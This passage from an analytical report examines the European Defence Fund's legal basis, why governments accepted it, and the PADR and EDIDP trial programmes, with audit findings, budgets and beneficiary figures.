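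The Commission has the stronger argument on Article 41(2), at least in English, because a grant to a company is not an "operation" in the usual military sense. Fischer-Lescano reasoned from the word "measures", which is closer to the German text and much broader. Every language version has equal force, so the wording cannot settle the matter. His point about the Agency is harder to answer because Article 45 describes much of what the Fund does, although it does not make this the Agency's exclusive task. Fischer-Lescano also acknowledged that Article 179(3) TFEU, which puts all EU research activity under the TFEU's research rules, could be read in the Commission's favour. That reading would justify the research grants but not the larger sum for development, because Article 173 has no such clause.

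Few opponents could test this in court. Member states, the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can challenge an EU law without showing that it affects them individually, but these bodies had created the Fund. In June 2021 the Left's group in the German parliament tried a legal challenge in Germany. In its published application (Linksfraktion 2021), with Fischer-Lescano as counsel, the group accused the German government and the Bundestag of failing in their duty to keep the EU within its powers.

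Article 173 has since become much less controversial. When the Council adopted SAFE in 2025 under an emergency article that gave the Parliament no vote, the Parliament went to the Court of Justice. A paper from the Council of the European Union (2025) records the Parliament's main argument, that the scheme was defence-industrial policy and the Council should therefore have used Article 173.

### Why governments agreed

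Governments had kept the Commission away from defence budgets for decades, and researchers disagree about what changed. Haroche provides the fullest evidence on the Fund's origins. Between September 2017 and March 2018, he carried out 23 anonymous interviews with officials from the Commission, the European Defence Agency, national governments and industry, and with members of the Parliament. He worked at a research institute of the French armed forces ministry. He finished before the final budget talks, so his interviews are better evidence of where the proposal came from than of why governments accepted the eventual deal.

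Many accounts begin with three shocks: Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, the British vote to leave the EU in June 2016 and Donald Trump's election that November. Juncker announced the Fund eight weeks before Trump's election, so the election does not explain the proposal, although some of Haroche's interviewees considered Trump the most important of the three. His victory could still have made governments more receptive when they discussed the plan that December. The commitment to a preparatory action dates from December 2013, before the Crimean crisis. Brexit is a more plausible cause, since Britain had long resisted defence cooperation at EU level, but the Commission official who made this point to Haroche allowed that the timing "might be a coincidence".

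Haroche puts more weight on the Commission's initiative, which he traces step by step. In June 2015 a Commission strategy note, to which Juncker's defence adviser Michel Barnier contributed, mentioned a "European investment fund for defence". A year later, when Juncker asked commissioners for ideas for his speech, Bieńkowska's staff suggested a defence fund. Barnier advised Juncker to accept because France would back it. The announcement surprised even the Commission's defence task force, which had to fit the Fund into the Action Plan at the last minute. This is good evidence that governments did not dictate the proposal. But Commission officials, who had an interest in appearing decisive, supplied part of this account, and Barnier's advice shows that they were already considering what a large member state would support.

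In a later article, *Supranationalism strikes back*, Haroche uses neofunctionalism to explain these events. This is the theory that integration in one field creates pressure for integration in others, and that EU institutions promote it. He argues that the Commission used its economic powers to move into defence. *Half-hearted or pragmatic* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, attributing much of the outcome to the Commission's skill in reinterpreting existing rules and using the gaps in them. Both accounts explain how the Commission could act, but they are less useful for explaining why governments allowed it to when they could have voted the proposal down.

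Industry pressure explains the research window better than the capability window. The Group of Personalities had asked only for the research window, and Haroche's account of how the idea of a capability window reached Juncker in the summer of 2016 mentions no companies. But Bieńkowska had chaired the Group, so her staff would already have known what the industry wanted.

National interests are most visible in the bargaining over the EDIDP. The Commission expected that a programme benefiting only the main arms producers (in its view France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden) would not win a qualified majority, so it set aside money for projects that included small firms from other countries. Countries with little arms industry pressed for more. Sweden, where foreign companies own part of the industry, wanted looser ownership rules than France did. Governments also made sure that the Commission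 could adopt a spending plan only with the explicit support of a qualified majority of them.

The governments gave up less than the phrase "defence fund" suggests. *Lessons from EU Space Programmes for Collective Defence* predicts that the Commission will be unable to turn its authority over the Fund into influence over the use of force, and governments that expected the same had less to fear from agreeing. But not every government got what it wanted. France, whose support Barnier had counted on, first proposed that a board of national defence officials write the EDIDP's spending plans and approve them unanimously. The Commission's lawyers rejected the idea, and France later failed to get the €10 billion it wanted.

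## The two trial programmes and what they tested

The Commission tested the research half of the Fund through the €90 million Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) and the development half through the €500 million European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP). The European Court of Auditors' *The Preparatory action on defence research* (2023) is the fullest account of PADR and was the Court's first audit of defence.

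### How PADR worked

Each year the Commission wrote a work programme and published calls for proposals, most of them on a specific topic. To choose the topics, it set up what it called an "as-if" programme committee. This was a rehearsal for the Fund, since the rules for preparatory actions did not require a committee of national representatives. Its members, mostly from defence ministries, settled the topics by consensus, without a formal vote. The EDA attended as an observer, suggested topics and held extra meetings to help governments reach a common position.

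Before the committee met, ministries regularly asked their national arms companies about research already under way and used the answers to decide what to propose. The European Court of Auditors also mentions topics that the industry association ASD put forward in October 2015, and calls this dialogue a valuable basis for the work programmes. This is better evidence that industry influenced the research agenda than the Group of Personalities' report, which left the choice of topics open. More than two-thirds of the topics and projects also matched priorities in the EDA's 2014 capability plan, but the plan was so broad that a match was easy to achieve. The Commission itself thought it too broad to apply fully to such a small programme.

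The EDA ran most of PADR for the Commission under an agreement of 31 May 2017. It published the calls, organised the evaluation, picked the winners, signed the grants and monitored the work for 15 of the 18 projects. The Commission drafted the calls, checked proposals for security problems and managed the other three projects itself, to compare direct management with delegation to the EDA.

Organisations from any EU country or Norway could apply, normally in groups of at least three organisations from three countries. Grants could cover all eligible costs, with overheads set at a flat 25% of direct costs. The Group had wanted more than 25%, and some participants later complained that the flat rate did not cover their real overheads.

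Three independent experts scored each proposal on excellence, impact and the quality of the plan for carrying it out. Other experts reviewed ethical and legal questions. Suitable evaluators were scarce because they needed both defence knowledge and a national security clearance.

For the three projects it managed itself, the Commission tried an open call named "Challenging the future", which let applicants choose their own subject. Applicants first sent a short outline, to spare small firms and newcomers the cost of a full proposal. Military experts from the member states then scored the outlines, with each country dividing a fixed number of points among them. The call drew 52 proposals. The Commission invited full versions of the best 12 and funded three. Six of the organisations in the winning teams were new to the programme, but one large company took part in all three projects and in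 seven others.

### The 18 projects

The projects ranged from body armour to a railgun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force.

| Subject | Projects | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned systems | OCEAN2020 (surveillance at sea), ARTUS (a swarm of ground vehicles to support infantry), INTERACT (common technical standards) | €38.5 million |
| Electronics and sensors | EXCEED (secure chips), CROWN (combined radar, communications and electronic warfare), METAMASK (adaptive masking) | €23.4 million |
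| Weapons | TALOS (high-power laser), PILUM (railgun) | €6.9 million |
| Soldiers' equipment | ACAMS II (camouflage), GOSSRA (a common design for soldiers' electronics), VESTLIFE (body armour) | €6.5 million |
| Artificial intelligence | AIDED (finding hidden explosives), SPINAR (neural-network hardware for radio signals), PRIVILEGE (encryption for AI) | €4.4 million |
| Navigation and quantum technology | OPTIMISE, QUANTAQUEST | €3.0 million |
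| Technology and market forecasting | PYTHIA, SOLOMON | €2.8 million |

The budgets add up to €85.5 million. They exclude the evaluators' costs and the EDA's fee, which explain most or all of the difference from €90 million.

OCEAN2020 had €35.5 million, or 42% of the project money. Leonardo, an Italian company whose head had sat in the Group, led a consortium of 43 organisations from more than a dozen countries, including a NATO body. The call was for a demonstration of how unmanned systems could give naval commanders a better picture of their surroundings. The project had to use technology that already worked in the laboratory and end with a demonstration in realistic conditions.

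The consortium tested its design in two live naval operations, one in the Mediterranean and one in the Baltic. The main product was a demonstration version of a maritime operations centre, which combines data from different sources for the commander. The trials also let Leonardo check how well the systems worked together. The auditors counted the project as a success, and a 2022 EDF call on underwater swarms and teams of manned and unmanned vehicles builds directly on it. However, the project was still a proof of concept and did not establish whether any navy would buy the result.

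### What the auditors found

The auditors asked whether PADR had properly prepared the EU to spend much more on defence. They analysed 12 of the 18 projects, which accounted for 87% of the funding, and interviewed officials and project leaders in five countries. They also surveyed ministries and participants. All the project coordinators replied, but only 14 member states did, so the survey reflects the views of grant-holders better than those of governments.

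Their main finding was that more than half of the PADR projects had only just started, or had not started at all, when the first EDF calls opened in June 2021. Only two had closed. One of these, PYTHIA, studied ways to forecast military technology. It did not meet all its objectives and lost part of its funding.

For the 12 projects, the wait from call to signed grant ranged from seven to 30 months and averaged just over a year and a half. Companies needed security clearances for their sites and staff, and some grant agreements went through many drafts. The pandemic then made it harder to exchange classified information. EXCEED's end date slipped from January 2022 to April 2025. Faster paperwork would have helped, but projects lasting two or three years could hardly have reported in time for the Fund's planned start in 2021, since PADR awarded its last grants from the 2019 budget.

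Science|Business' *Not ready for war* (2023) said PADR "did not fulfil its purpose". The auditors themselves were milder, concluding that PADR had provided some lessons but that the lack of time and results had reduced its value as a test. PADR was more useful as a trial of procedures. The Commission kept PADR's open calls and fixed-sum grants for the Fund, adopted a longer list of award criteria and allowed participants to claim their actual overheads. It dropped the two-stage evaluation, which took too much staff time.

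The Commission did not keep the EDA in charge, although all the project coordinators and all five ministries that the auditors interviewed had praised the agency's management. Under the Fund, the Commission manages projects itself unless it can justify an exception. It told the auditors that this lets national representatives give an opinion on both the work programme and the choice of winners, and keeps to the annual budget cycle that the Parliament prefers. That is a reasonable argument about control, but managing projects directly also meant the Commission had to build up a large staff quickly. It estimated it would need 55 people to run the Fund in 2021 and 139 by 2027.

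The projects began without a plan for what would happen to their results, and their grant agreements had only general clauses on further research, production or purchase. Participants had to write "special reports" for governments, much like the summaries that the Group had proposed. But a ministry had to justify its request to see one, and three of the five ministries said that access was difficult. By the end of September 2022, only five member states had asked for reports, on eight projects. Four projects (OCEAN2020, GOSSRA, VESTLIFE and ACAMS II) led to follow-up work or calls under the Fund. GOSSRA also resulted in a non-binding NATO recommendation on standards.

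The auditors recommended two-year work programmes, simpler procedures, better coordination of the EU's defence planning tools, a review of whether bodies such as the EDA should manage more projects, and a long-term strategy for getting the technology into use. The Commission accepted all of these, according to The Brussels Times' *Lack of EU strategy on defence spending delays military support to Ukraine*. The EDA and the member states had already concluded that joint research needed more systematic planning, and in December 2018 they approved a shared research agenda. The ministries the auditors interviewed said that the first EDF work programmes had made only limited use of such planning tools.

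### The rules of the EDIDP

The EDIDP paid for the stage between research and production, which covered studies, design, prototypes, testing and certification. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092* (2018) required each project to include at least three companies or other economic bodies from three member states. From the prototype stage onwards, at least two governments also had to intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way, a condition that PADR did not have.

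Participants had to be based in the EU. This excluded Norway, but British organisations still counted as EU ones. Companies under foreign control could take part only with guarantees approved by their host government, a requirement that the Fund later adopted. A participant could use its facilities outside the EU if there was no ready substitute within it, but had to pay for that work itself.

The EU could pay up to 20% of the cost of a prototype and up to 100% of the cost of other work. Several bonuses could raise the 20% limit. PESCO projects could get ten percentage points more. Projects that gave at least 10% of the work to small firms could also get a bonus, which was higher if those firms came from countries other than those of the consortium's larger companies.

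An imaginary PESCO prototype has eligible costs of €40 million. Small firms from the larger companies' countries do 4% of the work by value, and small firms from other member states do 6%.

| Element | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Basic rate for a prototype | 20% |
| PESCO bonus | 10% |
| Small firms from the same countries (4%, counted once) | 4% |
| Small firms from other countries (6%, counted twice) | 12% |
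| **Maximum EU share** | **46%, or €18.4 million** |

Without the bonuses, the grant would be at most €8 million. If medium-sized companies with up to 3,000 staff did another 15% of the work, the bonuses would rise by ten points to 36. The regulation capped them at 35, so the EU could pay 55%, or €22 million.

In practice the EU's share was higher still. The European Commission's *European Defence Industrial Development Programme 2020* (2021) lists the cost of each project chosen in the 2020 round. Together they cost €186.3 million, of which EU grants covered €158.3 million, or 85%. Since grants could cover at most 55% of prototype costs, most of the money must have gone to studies, design and other work that the EU could fund in full. Governments and companies added about 18 cents for every euro from the EU. In 2017 the Commission had expected four euros of national money for each EU euro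 spent on development under the full Fund. The comparison is not exact, because later projects might include more prototypes, but the 2020 round gave little support to the idea that development grants would attract much larger national sums.

### Where the €500 million went

| Award | Projects | EU money |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 competition | 16 | €200.5 million |
| 2020 competition | 26 | €158.3 million |
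| Eurodrone, without competition | 1 | €100 million |
| ESSOR, without competition | 1 | €37 million |
| **Total** | **44** | **€495.8 million** |

The Eurodrone is a large, long-endurance surveillance drone, and ESSOR is a programme for secure military radios that work across national forces. The regulation allowed awards without a competition only in "duly justified and exceptional circumstances", yet these two programmes received 28% of the money. Occar, which manages joint arms programmes for several European governments, oversees both.

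The sources differ slightly on the totals. The European Commission's *EDF Info Days 2023* (2023) gives 44 projects and €500 million, which is the programme's budget. The awards total €4.2 million less, and running costs probably account for some of the difference. Counts of 42 projects leave out the two direct awards. A figure of €205 million for the 2019 round includes the three PADR projects from the open call, which cost a little over €4 million.

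### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

Six PADR projects dealt with unmanned systems or AI, and together they received half of the project funding. Almost all of that went to OCEAN2020, and the other five shared about €7 million.

In the 2020 EDIDP round, the Commission had a separate category for AI, but it awarded only €5.7 million there, to a single project. AI4DEF was meant to demonstrate how AI could help with military planning and decisions. Several larger projects involved unmanned systems:

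- **USSPS** (€19.5 million in total costs) would develop unmanned platforms for watching the sea.
- **MUSHER** (€13.7 million) would help crewed and uncrewed aircraft to operate together.
- **SEANICE** (€11.6 million) would do the same for submarine-hunting.
- **MIRICLE** (€9.8 million) would develop ways to clear sea mines, and was linked to a PESCO project on semi-autonomous systems.
- **ALTISS** (€3.0 million) would develop an automated swarm of surveillance drones.

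Together with AI4DEF, these projects made up about a third of the round's total costs. The Eurodrone is also an unmanned system, but "unmanned" does not mean that a machine makes the decisions, since a pilot on the ground can fly a drone.

The EDIDP regulation barred funding for weapons that international law prohibits, but did not itself exclude autonomous weapons. Its preamble made the eligibility of systems designed for "lethal strikes without any human control over the engagement decisions" depend on future developments in international law. No treaty specifically banned such weapons, so they were eligible in principle. The preamble also said that nothing in the regulation should hinder the legitimate use of unmanned systems, including for strikes on military targets. The Fund's stricter 2021 regulation excludes lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over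 the choice of human targets and the decision to attack them.

### Who received the money

PADR's 18 consortia had 201 places, counting an organisation once for each project it joined. Organisations from Italy filled 47 of these places and those from France 32. Germany and Spain came next, and the four countries together filled 60%. Thirty-one organisations filled almost half the places, and eight filled a quarter. The 18 project coordinators came from six countries, and ten of them were larger companies. More than 80% of the coordinators had worked with members of their consortium before.

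Limited competition helped the established companies. Two of the nine calls drew only one bid each, in part because few European companies could do the work. The Commission acknowledged that the more precisely ministries specify what they want, the fewer companies can compete. More than half of the evaluators came from four countries. The auditors reported no improper scoring, but two countries without a large arms industry told them that the EU and governments should have done more to spread the money.

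The 2020 EDIDP round was more open to small firms, which received 30% of the funding. The average project had 16 participants from seven countries. These figures leave out the €137 million in direct awards.

Companies from the Group of Personalities did well. Leonardo led OCEAN2020, PADR's largest project, and Airbus and Leonardo are two of the main companies behind the Eurodrone. The two projects received 23% of all the money awarded under the two programmes, although many other organisations shared it. This alone does not show favouritism, because Airbus and Leonardo are among Europe's largest arms companies and would probably have won a good deal of the money even if the Group had never existed. A proper test would compare each company's grants with its share of European arms sales and with the grants of similar companies outside the Group. The auditors did not publish PADR grants by company,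 and counts of participants do not show how much each one received.

Thales had no seat in the Group, yet it takes part in more than half of the Fund's projects. The comparison is only partial, but if membership had brought a decisive advantage, a large outsider should have done worse. The concentration of money looks more like an advantage shared by big, established companies in countries with strong arms industries. The critics' wider complaint could still be right, because the Group could have helped large companies in general, members or not, by recommending generous grants and company ownership of the results.
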